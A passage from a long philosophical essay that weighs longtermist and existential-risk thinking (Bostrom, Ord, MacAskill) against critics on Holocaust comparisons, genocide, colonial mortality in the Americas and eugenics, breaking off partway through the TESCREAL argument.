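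In June 2019, during a dispute over whether the US government's detention centres for migrants were concentration camps, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum announced that it "unequivocally rejects" efforts to draw analogies between the Holocaust and other events, past or present. Hundreds of scholars then signed an open letter in The New York Review of Books urging the museum's director to retract the statement, which they said made learning from the past almost impossible. Scholars understand events partly by comparing them, and one purpose of Holocaust education is to help people recognise dangerous developments early.

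A few months earlier, Edna Friedberg, a historian at the museum, had given a narrower and better reason for caution. She argued that careless Holocaust analogies demonise their targets and shut down discussion.

A ban on every analogy would rule out Torres's comparisons as well as Bostrom's, since Torres warns of future atrocities "comparable" to the Second World War and the Holocaust. It is also hard to reconcile with the museum's own work on preventing genocide, which relies on warning signs that earlier genocides had in common. So the scholars who signed the letter had the better case. But their defence of comparison only partly supports Bostrom. They value comparisons for showing how such crimes come about, so they are defending comparisons of cause, like those that Anders and Schell drew between genocide and nuclear war. The fact that extinction would kill more than a thousand times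 as many people as the Holocaust does not explain how a genocide happens.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Gabriel Motzkin, in *The Uniqueness of the Holocaust* (1996), argued that the Holocaust was distinctive because the Nazis combined extermination with humiliation, treating Jews as outside humanity while killing them. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause far more deaths than the Nazis did, but it would not humiliate its victims. If Margalit and Motzkin are right, comparing death tolls cannot make the Holocaust less distinctive, because the number of deaths is not what set it apart.

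This suggests that people who compare an atrocity with something else should say in what respect they are comparing the two, get the facts right, and not present the result as a verdict on the whole event. Bostrom meets part of this standard in 2002, because he specifies the total amount of suffering and happiness and the long-term fate of the species. But he does so only in the sentence after he calls the worst catastrophes "mere ripples", which sounds like a verdict on everything about them.

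Critics also have to represent Bostrom accurately. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, wrote that Bostrom regards events "such as the Holocaust and the Atlantic Slave Trade" as mere ripples, but neither is on Bostrom's list of such events.

### How much a world war weighs

Torres's complaint about weight has better evidence than the ripples passage. The Current Affairs essay quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying that people evaluating actions can often "simply ignore" effects within the next century, or even the next thousand years. They wrote that these effects serve as little more than tie-breakers.

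Someone in 1938 who used this method to decide whether to try to prevent the coming war would have ignored everything from the invasion of Poland to the liberation of the camps, because it all lay within the next seven years. Greaves and MacAskill did hedge the claim with "often" and "in the first instance", and the war's later consequences, including nuclear weapons, would still have counted. But the murder of six million people would have counted mainly for its later effects, and this is the strongest ground for saying that the victims are given too little weight.

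Torres also imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other slightly raises the probability that 10^14 people will exist in the far future. By Greaves and MacAskill's own figures, reducing extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives, so they would have to toss a coin to decide. Torres expects readers to find this appalling.

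The coin toss doesn't imply that a million lives are trivial. The second button is worth pressing only because each life is worth so much. On the total view, every person murdered in the Holocaust counts in full, and so does every future person. The victims lose out because money and effort are limited and, on that view, protecting future people takes priority. Balwit can truthfully say that a world war is just as bad as it was before anyone thought about the year one million, but people may still die in the next war because those who could have prevented it were working on something else.

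How far extinction risk outweighs a world war depends on the forecast number of future lives. The table shows how large a cut in this century's extinction risk would be worth as much as preventing, with certainty, a war that kills 70 million people. The middle rows use Thorstad's model with ten billion lives a century, and the last row uses Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives.

| What the sum counts | Equivalent cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
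|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 0.8 |
| Future people, at 20% risk in every century | 0.14 |
| Future people, at 0.1% risk in every century | 0.0007 |
| Bostrom's billion years, with survival certain | 0.0000007 |

All four rows rank extinction as worse than a world war. But very few policies could plausibly reduce the risk of extinction by 0.8 points, so somebody who counts only living people will treat preventing a world war as one of the most valuable things anyone could do. The same is roughly true of somebody who counts future people but is pessimistic about how long humanity will last. In the bottom row, preventing a world war is worth less than any measurable reduction in extinction risk, because that row combines the total view with a long and safe future.

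Maxipok goes further than any row of the table, because it gives no weight to a disaster that leaves existential risk unchanged. If two policies carry the same existential risk but one allows a war that kills 70 million people, maxipok provides no reason to choose the other. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb in 2002 and said there were moral aims other than preventing a terminal global disaster. Those aims can break the tie in favour of preventing the war. But his qualification doesn't settle which policy to choose when the one that allows the war also carries a very slightly lower risk of extinction, which is the case that worries Torres.

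### Whether later versions escape the charge

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, thinks that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are correct. But in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021), he argues that Ord and other recent writers have dropped the assumptions behind the problems. Their case does not depend on total utilitarianism, since other moral traditions also give people reasons to prevent extinction, or on simulated minds, since trillions of people could live on Earth alone.

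Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe also leaves open what humanity should do with its potential. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which people would decide this before changing human nature or settling much of space. Belfield understands Ord to mean that doing neither would be a legitimate choice and need not count as a catastrophe.

In the forum discussion, Torres said the target of the criticism was "Bostromism", a combination of total utilitarianism and transhumanism. In the reply to Balwit, Torres also included recent work by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. Belfield's answer applies mainly to this wider target.

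Leaving simulated minds out of the count makes little difference to the complaint that atrocities are given too little weight. If humanity stays on Earth for another 700,000 years, with ten billion people born each century, there will be 70 trillion future people. Their loss would be equivalent to a million Second World Wars. That total is tiny compared with the numbers Torres quotes from Bostrom, but the war would still be only a millionth of the loss, which is small enough to count as a ripple.

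Belfield's point about probability answers the charge better. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent. Cutting a one-in-six risk of extinction by a tenth would save, in expectation, about 138 million people now alive, nearly twice the death toll of the Second World War. The case for such policies therefore doesn't require weighing the victims of past wars against trillions of unborn people. However, the figure is only as reliable as Ord's estimate, which includes some catastrophes that people would survive.

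### What the living owe the dead

One of the moral traditions Belfield mentions is based on obligations to the past. Ord develops it in *The Precipice*, drawing on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. People cannot do much for their ancestors, so Ord suggests that each generation repays what it received by helping the next. On this view, a generation that let humanity end would betray the trust of everyone who had worked for the future.

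In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard imagine that everyone alive agrees to bring about humanity's extinction. On some views this wrongs nobody, because no living person objects and no future people will exist to complain. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that it wrongs our forebears. Many of them gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, and ending humanity would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

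If they are right, past suffering is a reason to care about extinction, so the two do not simply compete for attention. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) criticises the argument in two ways. One is that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If a soldier died in Normandy in 1944 to free the French from the Nazis, his sacrifice achieved its purpose within a year, and an extinction in 2300 would not undo that. If he died so that humanity could flourish for as long as possible, extinction would cut the benefit short, but most soldiers probably had something closer to the first purpose in mind.

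She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. If they don't, a generation that has no children denies no one a benefit, and it is unclear what good of the soldier's that generation has wasted.

Kaczmarek and Beard have answered that a person who makes a sacrifice for others entrusts them with a duty to get as much value from it as they can. But a trust normally needs somebody to accept it, and people who benefit from a sacrifice made before they were born have not agreed to anything. They may owe gratitude, but that is much less demanding than a duty to get as much value as possible from the sacrifice, which might oblige them to have more children than they want.

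The argument also fits soldiers much better than victims of atrocities. The Jews whom the Nazis murdered did not give up their lives for posterity, though some victims did work for the future. In the Warsaw Ghetto, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum and his colleagues secretly collected documents about how Jews there lived and died, and buried them in metal boxes and milk cans. Almost all of the group were killed, but searchers found two of the three caches after the war. The group wanted later generations to know what had happened. Extinction would defeat that purpose, as Schell's point about who is left to respond implies, but it would also be defeated if people survived but stopped caring about the archive.

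### Injustice and the long view

Kessler believes longtermists are among the people who stop caring. He argues that they make the future so important that the past becomes an "inconsequential foundation for action". He draws on Walter Benjamin, a German-Jewish philosopher who wrote his *Theses on the Philosophy of History* in 1940 while trying to escape the Nazis and died by suicide soon afterwards. Benjamin objected to histories of steady progress because they treat defeated and murdered people as debris on the way to something better. He wanted historians to take fragments of those people's lives out of that story and set them beside the present.

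Kessler admits that longtermism is not a doctrine of progress. Believers in progress need the past as evidence that things get better, while longtermists look to projections of the future and think that everything could still be lost. In his view, this makes longtermists even less interested in the past. One example he gives of what they overlook is the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where the labour of enslaved people helped to enrich All Souls College, Oxford, the college where Parfit spent his career. Kessler suggests that historians could use the surviving records to learn how people on the plantation resisted, for example by refusing the slaveholders' religion and keeping their own. Historians could then ask why money for thinking about the future collects in places like Oxford.

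Part of this criticism applies to anyone who judges actions only by their consequences, not just to longtermists. Nobody can now improve the lives of the dead, so someone who judges this way will not take those lives into account, even if they look only at next year's consequences. Longtermists do study past injustice, too. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* discusses the abolition of slavery at length.

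MacAskill studies abolition for evidence of how a society's values change, whereas Kessler thinks that the past creates obligations in the present. Such an obligation is like a debt. A bank may not keep a customer's savings just because it has found a better use for them. Likewise, if All Souls owes something to the descendants of the people enslaved at Codrington, it owes it even if the money would do more good in a laboratory. A theory that consists only of a sum of future wellbeing cannot account for that kind of reason, and this is a real gap.

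Codrington also raises a problem for Ord's picture of inheritance. Enslaved people passed on wealth to later generations, but they never chose to give it. Gratitude is an odd response to stolen wealth, and the usual remedy is to return it. Ord's argument concerns what we owe to people who gave willingly, while Kessler's concerns debts that arise from other people's theft. Someone could accept both arguments, since extinction would also end all reparations. But, preventing extinction and paying reparations compete for money, and neither Ord nor Kessler says how to divide it.

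In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that a fascination with extinction makes any disaster with survivors seem less urgent. She objects in particular to discussions of whether global warming would "only" kill billions of people. Huge numbers of people are already dying or losing their homes because of climate change, and she thinks longtermists treat this as relatively insignificant.

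The argument here makes a jump like the one in Torres's fourth step, since climate change can be less urgent than something else and still be urgent. Crary has a more specific complaint about Ord, who thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, through political instability, than directly. She asks why that should make it a lower priority. By itself it shouldn't, because a death in a war that began with a drought is as bad as a death from the drought itself. Ord can rank other dangers higher only if he thinks they are more likely to end in extinction once the indirect routes are included.

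Crary does not think that dropping the emphasis on extinction would be enough. Peter Singer inspired much of effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew. He has proposed concentrating on poverty and education, which would do good whether or not this is a decisive moment in history. Crary replies that effective altruists also try to measure wellbeing from no particular point of view, and therefore cannot see injustices that people can only understand through their history.

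Two imaginary famines, each killing 100,000 people, make it easier to judge Crary's reply. Drought causes one, and an occupying army that confiscates the grain causes the other. If we only count deaths, the famines are equal. Crary is right that the method misses something, but she overstates how much. An effective altruist who wants to stop the second famine has good reason to learn about the army and the history of the occupation, since food aid will not help if soldiers steal it. Crary reports a similar argument, that effective altruists could in principle use the qualitative measures found in sociology and political theory, but she dismisses it too quickly. The method cannot account for the survivors' claim against the army after the famine is over. They are owed their grain, and perhaps a trial, even if neither would save another life.

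### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Torres, Kessler and Crary make a psychological claim as well as a moral one. They think that people who focus on humanity's far future will care less about what has happened to actual people. Critics of talk about AI and extinction often make a related claim, that such talk distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the journal PNAS.

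Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

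This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that each new worry displaces an old one. It is weaker evidence about the people Torres has in mind. Reading a few headlines is very different from adopting a moral theory, and although people can take on a second worry without giving up the first, money given to one cause can't also go to another. Longtermists rank risks in order to move resources, and Balwit acknowledges that they put fewer into climate change than into biosecurity or AI safety, partly because climate change already receives much more money.

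The experiments also did not involve past atrocities. To test Torres's charge, researchers could show one group Bostrom's sentence about ripples, show a second group a plain statement that extinction would be worse than the Second World War, and show a third group neither. They could then ask all three groups how grave the Holocaust was and how much governments should spend on preventing genocide. If only the first group gave lower answers than the third, the cause would be Bostrom's wording, but if the second group did too, the cause would be the ranking of extinction as worse than the war.

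## Genocide and colonisation as the end of a world

No recorded atrocity meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods fault the definition, calling his threshold "incredibly and unnecessarily high". They argue that genocide should count as an existential catastrophe, whereas Torres objected mainly to how little weight longtermists give to atrocities.

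Schuster and Woods base their main argument against Bostrom on his own test. Bostrom accepts that a permanent and drastic loss can be existential even if humanity survives it. Schuster and Woods reply that people who commit genocide want this kind of permanent change, because they want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth and impose a new one. They cite the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who described concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. They add that no political system can guarantee that people will renounce such violence, so everyone remains under threat of it.

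They also object that nobody could verify an existential catastrophe, since everyone would be dead. This is true of extinction but not of a permanent tyranny. Even for extinction the objection is weak, because people take precautions such as wearing seat belts against their own deaths, which they couldn't verify either.

### Counting papers

Schuster and Woods also accuse researchers on existential risk of ignoring research on genocide. Bostrom had complained in 2013 that the Scopus database listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. In March 2020, Schuster and Woods ran a similar search and added JSTOR, a database mainly of humanities and social science:

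| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| Dung beetles | 2,103 | not given |
| Existential risk | just over 100 | just over 100 |

The JSTOR figure for human extinction is hard to believe if it refers to the exact phrase. It is half the figure for "extinction" alone, so it probably counts every document that contains both words, including studies of how human hunters killed off the mammoths. The Scopus figures look more reliable, and if anything they support Bostrom. There were about 72 papers on genocide for every one on human extinction, and papers on human extinction had not become more common relative to papers on dung beetles since 2013.

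Schuster and Woods argue more convincingly that a search for "human extinction" misses the work of many people who study nuclear war or engineered diseases, because they don't use Bostrom's terms. But neither database can show whether researchers on existential risk neglect genocide. That would require counting how often papers on existential risk cite historians of genocide.

In The Good Robot's interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Woods conceded that their book focuses on the field's early model and that many researchers now study a wider range of threats. He thought popular coverage still follows the early model and pays almost no attention to race or colonialism.

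### Peoples who live after a catastrophe

Schuster and Woods rely on the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte for the claim that many peoples have already been through an apocalypse. Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) discusses stories of climate crisis rather than research on existential risk. He lists what non-Indigenous people dread most about such a crisis: the collapse of ecosystems, the loss of species, economic crashes, forced relocation and the disintegration of cultures. He argues, drawing on Candis Callison's work on the Arctic, that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through all of these.

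One of Whyte's examples is his own people, the Potawatomi. In the nineteenth century, many of them had to leave the Great Lakes for Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate was different and the plants and animals were unfamiliar. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer therefore sees today's climate change as the second time her people have been forced to adapt to a new climate. Whyte adds that when colonisers cut people off from a plant their customs depend on, the effect on those people is comparable to the plant's extinction.

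In For The Wild's *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*, Whyte also said that his ancestors would have considered the present a dystopia, as extreme as those in many Hollywood films. Outsiders control most of the land and the institutions, and most Americans have never heard of the Anishinaabe, the wider group of peoples to which the Potawatomi belong. A story about a stable world on the verge of crisis leaves out people whose world collapsed long ago.

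This is a good reason not to call those hardships unprecedented. It isn't a precedent for extinction, since Whyte's argument depends on descendants who can look back. But Bostrom's definition also includes disasters whose survivors can never rebuild, and peoples who kept a society going after losing most of their members and land know a lot about rebuilding. Their experience is an imperfect guide to a global collapse, because they had to rebuild under governments that kept their land, while survivors of a collapse might have plenty of land but nobody to help them.

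### Whose world is supposed to end

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask whose world writers on human extinction expect to end. They conclude that this literature is about securing "white futures" rather than the future in general, and they look for better futures in Black, Indigenous and other non-white traditions of imagining the future.

One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested in 2008 that it might make sense to stock underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. If a disaster killed everyone else, these people would know how to live without industry. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson quotes Mitchell and Chaudhury as writing that he "quite literally" proposed imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. He answered that he had meant to hire them,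 and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange. He had written that the people in the refuge would need to be disciplined enough to wait there peacefully, which refers to patience rather than guards. A milder and fairer criticism would be that his plan treats foraging and farming as stages on the way back to industry, when foragers who inherited the Earth might prefer to go on foraging.

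Extinction would kill everyone, and more than three quarters of people live in Asia and Africa. Preventing it would therefore mostly benefit people who are not white, whatever the motives of those who write about it. The question "whose world?" is harder to answer when a catastrophe leaves survivors, because somebody has to decide what counts as humanity's potential. *Democratising Risk* argues that any definition based on lost value ties the field to the values of a particular group. It recommends studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.

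### The Americas after 1492

The Indigenous population of the Americas collapsed in the century after Columbus arrived. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, estimate that it fell by about 90 per cent, from 60.5 million in 1492 to some 6 million by 1600. The paper's highlights, reproduced in New Savanna's *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019), put the deaths at 56 million. PRI's article on the research, *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), calls this the largest human mortality event in proportion to the world's population.

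Nobody counted the population before the epidemics, which often spread ahead of the European explorers. Some early and mid-twentieth-century scholars accepted later colonial censuses as if few people had died before them, so their estimates were very low. Others worked backwards from tribute records, which requires guessing how many people paid and how much. One such study estimated that central Mexico alone had 25.3 million people, but a critic who examined its uncertainties concluded that the true number could be anywhere from 2.2 to 28 million.

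Koch and colleagues added up 119 published regional estimates in every possible combination. Half of the totals lie between 44.8 and 78.2 million. The researchers did not judge the quality of the estimates, so this range shows how much scholars disagree and does not imply a 50 per cent chance that the true figure lies inside it.

The table compares several estimates with the threshold of a tenth of humanity. Besides their own figures, Koch and colleagues discuss the often-quoted figure of 40 million, William Denevan's 54 million and Henry Dobyns's 112 million. Each row assumes that 90 per cent of the estimated population was lost and that the rest of the world had 460 million people, in line with common estimates of about 500 million for the whole world in 1500.

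| Population of the Americas in 1492 | Loss at 90% | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million (often quoted) | 36 million | 7.2% |
| 44.8 million (Koch and colleagues, lower end) | 40 million | 8.0% |
| 54 million (Denevan) | 49 million | 9.5% |
| 60.5 million (Koch and colleagues, best estimate) | 54 million | 10.5% |
| 78.2 million (Koch and colleagues, upper end) | 70 million | 13.1% |
| 112 million (Dobyns) | 101 million | 17.6% |

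The best estimate only just reaches the threshold, and would fall below it if the starting population were slightly smaller or the world population larger. Eos, a science magazine that reported the same study, says that the 60 million were a tenth of humanity, in which case losing nine tenths of them would be a loss of 9 per cent of humanity. In two older datasets, the starting population is about 41 million and the assumed losses are smaller, at 65 and 76 per cent, which lowers the share to between 5 and 6 per cent.

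Even the highest estimates of the population collapse in the Americas have two problems. The collapse lasted about a century and consisted of many epidemics and wars, so it is debatable whether it was one event. On the best estimate, it removed about 0.1 per cent of humanity a year, compared with 0.5 per cent for the Second World War. Subtracting the population of 1600 from that of 1492 also does not show how many people disease and violence killed, because nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, and part of the fall consists of children who were never born.

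Scholars also dispute how much of the collapse was genocide. Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause, made worse by war, enslavement and hunger. The 1948 United Nations Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group, and sixteenth-century Europeans, who knew nothing about germs, cannot have planned the first epidemics. But they chose to enslave people and take their land, which killed many directly and made it harder for the rest to survive disease.

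The philosopher Claudia Card notes that scholars disagree about whether knowingly destroying a group while pursuing some other aim counts as genocide. Israel Charny, one of the scholars she discusses, thinks it does, and would therefore count Stalin's famine as genocide. On either view, it is more accurate to say that the collapse included genocides than that the whole collapse was one.

Estimates of how many Taíno lived on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola when Columbus landed there in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million. Despite this uncertainty, historians can say that Spanish rule destroyed Taíno society within a few decades.

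### What is lost when a people ends

Raphael Lemkin, a lawyer who had fled from Poland to the United States, invented the word "genocide" for losses of this kind. Lemkin (1944), in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, described genocide as a coordinated plan to wipe out a national group by destroying the "essential foundations" of its life. These foundations included the group's institutions, language, religion and economy, as well as the safety and lives of its members. In his account, the perpetrators attack individuals for belonging to the group.

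Lemkin did not think genocide had to involve mass killing. In an article on Gariwo's website *Genocide*, he compared its victims to plants that wither and die after a blight. The historian Dirk Moses argues in *The Holocaust, Genocide and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem* that Lemkin made the concept broad for political reasons, to cover both the Jewish and the non-Jewish victims of Nazi occupation. The 1948 convention narrowed the concept but kept two kinds of act that need not kill anyone: preventing births within a group and forcibly transferring its children to another.

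Card (2003), in *Genocide and Social Death*, asks what distinguishes genocide from other mass murder. Her answer starts from "social vitality", the relationships, both among living people and between generations, that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. Social death is the loss of that vitality. In her account, individuals suffer this harm as members of a group whose common life has been destroyed, and the group does not count as an additional victim.

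This explains why removing children can be genocidal even if they are well fed and grow up healthy. Their parents have nobody to pass anything on to, and the children may never fully belong anywhere. It also explains why Card counts Hitler's sterilisation programme and the laws that left German Jews stateless as parts of the Holocaust, though others might call them preludes. She even questions whether physical death is always worse than social death. *Social death and the loss of a ‘world’* (2017), based on interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan, concludes that her concept is a good guide to what survivors of genocide have lost.

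Suppose one massacre kills 10,000 people scattered across a country of 50 million, and another kills 10,000 of the last 10,500 speakers of a language. The death tolls are equal, but the 500 survivors of the second massacre have lost nearly everyone who could understand their jokes, marry their children according to their customs or remember the same stories. Card's account explains why the second massacre is worse.

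This account explains less if nobody survives, because the dead have lost their lives along with everything else. Someone who thinks the end of a people is still a further loss needs something like Frick's view that humanity has value for its own sake, much as a language does. Anyone who uses that comparison to explain why extinction is special already grants that losing a language is bad. They should therefore agree that killing the last members of a people destroys something besides those members, as Parfit thought killing the last 1 per cent of humanity would.

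### Whether to call genocide existential

A further loss of this kind can make a genocide much worse than the deaths alone would, without making it an existential risk. Schuster and Woods confuse what perpetrators want with what they could achieve when they argue that genocide is an existential risk. The Nazis wanted to remake humanity permanently, but even if a genocide completely destroys one people, the rest of humanity still has most of its potential.

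The destruction of a people always removes some human possibilities for ever, but a loss must be drastic as well as permanent to be an existential catastrophe. The disappearance of feudal knights also removed a way of being human, and nobody regards it as an existential catastrophe.

A better version of Schuster and Woods's argument would count together all the peoples destroyed by colonisation. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes the Native American activist Winona LaDuke, who says that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere. If humanity's potential consists largely in the variety of its peoples, the loss of so many might qualify as drastic. But Schuster and Woods would have to defend this idea of potential, and show that the thousands of remaining peoples could not develop a comparable variety.

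Their remark that the threat of genocide hangs over everyone is more persuasive as a claim about causes. If people have repeatedly tried to exterminate one another, it would be foolish to assume that nobody will ever try to exterminate everyone. Genocide is therefore evidence about existential risk, and possibly a step towards an existential catastrophe, but this does not make each genocide an existential catastrophe in itself.

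Another option is to change the definition. Woods told The Good Robot that expanding the meaning of "existential" was a large part of the book's aim. People already use the word more broadly when they talk about existential threats to a country or even a newspaper. Not all researchers use Bostrom's definition either. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, uses "existential risk" interchangeably with extinction risk, a narrower concept than Bostrom's.

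But widening the term would blur a useful distinction. "New conceptions require new terms", Lemkin wrote at the start of his chapter on genocide (the text is on PHDN, a French website about Holocaust denial). He coined a word because he wanted to name something that "murder" left out. Similarly, if "existential risk" covered both the end of a people and the end of everyone, researchers would soon need two more terms to tell them apart. The two risks can also require different responses. Keeping visitors out of one valley may protect an isolated people in the Amazon from a measles outbreak that threatens their existence, but it will not stop an engineered pandemic. It would be simpler to say whose existence is at risk, as Bostrom's awkwardly named "local terminal" class already does.

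People can keep his definition without using it as their only guide to what to do first. The law offers a parallel. Killing a person because of their religion was murder long before 1948, and making genocide a separate crime did not imply that ordinary murders were unimportant. A category for losses from which humanity can never recover can likewise exist alongside one for the loss of a people. Using the category of existential risk belittles genocide only when people combine it with a rule such as maxipok, which gives no weight to anything outside that category.

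The second category, the end of a people, needs its own weight because counting lives will never give it much. A people of 10,000 makes up about one in 830,000 of the world's population. If funders compare programmes only by the number of lives saved, protecting this people will come first only when it is cheap. Those who think the end of a people is a special kind of loss therefore have to reserve money or establish legal protection in advance, much as governments protect a rare species without calculating how many visitors would miss it.

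Having two categories does not settle what to do when they conflict. In the same Good Robot interview, Schuster recalled a lecture in which a well-known scholar of existential risk suggested studying how to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the climate. He said that most of these volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that he had heard nothing about asking for their consent. If planners considered only the risk to humanity, they would give little weight to the harm to the islanders. If they also considered the loss of a people, they would have to find out whether an eruption would destroy the islanders' society and ask for their consent first, but they would still have to decide what to do if the islanders refused.

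## Eugenics as an accusation and as a warning

Eugenicists also planned for the good of a whole population, and they rarely asked permission from the people their plans would harm. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) points out that the word literally means "good birth", which most parents want, but that it now brings to mind forced sterilisation and Nazi mass murder.

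Galton mainly wanted talented people to have more children, an aim that later eugenicists called positive eugenics. Negative eugenics, the attempt to stop other people from having children, did far more harm. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one. Officials called many of the victims "feeble-minded", a label loose enough to cover poor people and unmarried mothers.

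In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Carrie Buck was a young woman whose foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. The state claimed that Buck, her mother and her baby were all feeble-minded, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The baby later made her school's honour roll. Many people now consider the ruling one of the Court's worst mistakes, according to Science for the People's *Eugenics is Back*.

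Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under eugenic sterilisation laws. Seen & Unseen, a Christian online magazine, reports that over 20,000 of them were in California and that Oregon kept its law until 1983. In July 1933, within six months of taking power, Hitler's government passed a sterilisation law that borrowed from an American model statute. German doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it, or roughly one German in 170, compared with one American in 2,000.

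The Nazis began killing disabled people in 1939. By August 1941 they had gassed about 70,000 adults at six institutions. Hitler then officially stopped the programme, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Many of the men who had run the gas chambers moved to the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, so eugenics contributed staff and methods to the Holocaust as well as ideas. But eugenic sterilisation did not have to lead to murder, since Sweden and Denmark practised it for decades without killing the people they sterilised.

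### "Dysgenic pressures" and an old email

Many eugenicists feared that less intelligent people would have more children than others. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed a version of this fear, "dysgenic" pressures, among the crunches. He wrote that advanced civilisation might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. If this continued long enough, he wrote, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile" species.

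He then gave reasons not to worry much. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though he said it wasn't settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. He expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence and health. He also thought natural human evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue moot. He listed his scenarios roughly in order of probability and ranked this one third of the four crunches he named, above the possibility that the technology for a posthuman world proves too difficult, but he thought crunches as a whole were much less likely than sudden extinction.

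A rough calculation supports his claim about the speed. Geneticists estimate how fast a trait changes by multiplying its heritability (the share of the variation that comes from genes) by the gap between the average parent and the average person. If the heritability of IQ is one half, and parents, weighted by their number of children, score one point below average, each generation would lose half a point. A fall of 15 points would then take 30 generations, or about 750 years. In the twentieth century, scores in many countries rose by around three points a decade, fifteen times as fast as this hypothetical decline.

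The entry does not mention race. Gault and Pearson (2023), in *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, connected it with an email Bostrom sent as a student in the mid-1990s to a mailing list for extropians, an early transhumanist group. In a discussion of offensive ways of talking, he wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur. According to the excerpt in The Daily Beast, he also wrote that he might be wrong about the facts and that most people would hear the sentence as hatred.

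Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023 because he had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated it completely in *Apology for an Old Email* and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes causes disparities in cognitive capacity. He left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups.

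The Daily Beast noted that Nick Bostrom had not explicitly apologised for what he said about IQ. A critic wrote in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the passage on genes in his apology sounded like a dog-whistle and the whole letter like damage control. The Centre for Effective Altruism also condemned his words, according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

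The apology would have been better if he had said whether he still believed the sentence. In the 1990s he had said he thought it was true, so "then or now" needs more explanation than he gave.

He wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He explained that some academics use the word so broadly that it covers genetic screening during IVF, and that he favours wide parental choice, including some enhancements. Other academics called this evasive, but it shows that he rejects coercion and supports much of what his critics call the new eugenics.

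### From Julian Huxley to artificial general intelligence

Gebru and Torres made the fullest case against this new eugenics in the journal First Monday in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute that Gebru founded, says the paper asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI. Together with a discussion between the two, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

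1. Companies are racing to build AGI, although nobody can properly test such an undefined system for safety. Ordinary engineering does not explain why they want it.
2. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century tried to improve populations by influencing who had children.
3. Some of them asked why people should stop at improving humanity when they could transcend it. This idea became transhumanism.
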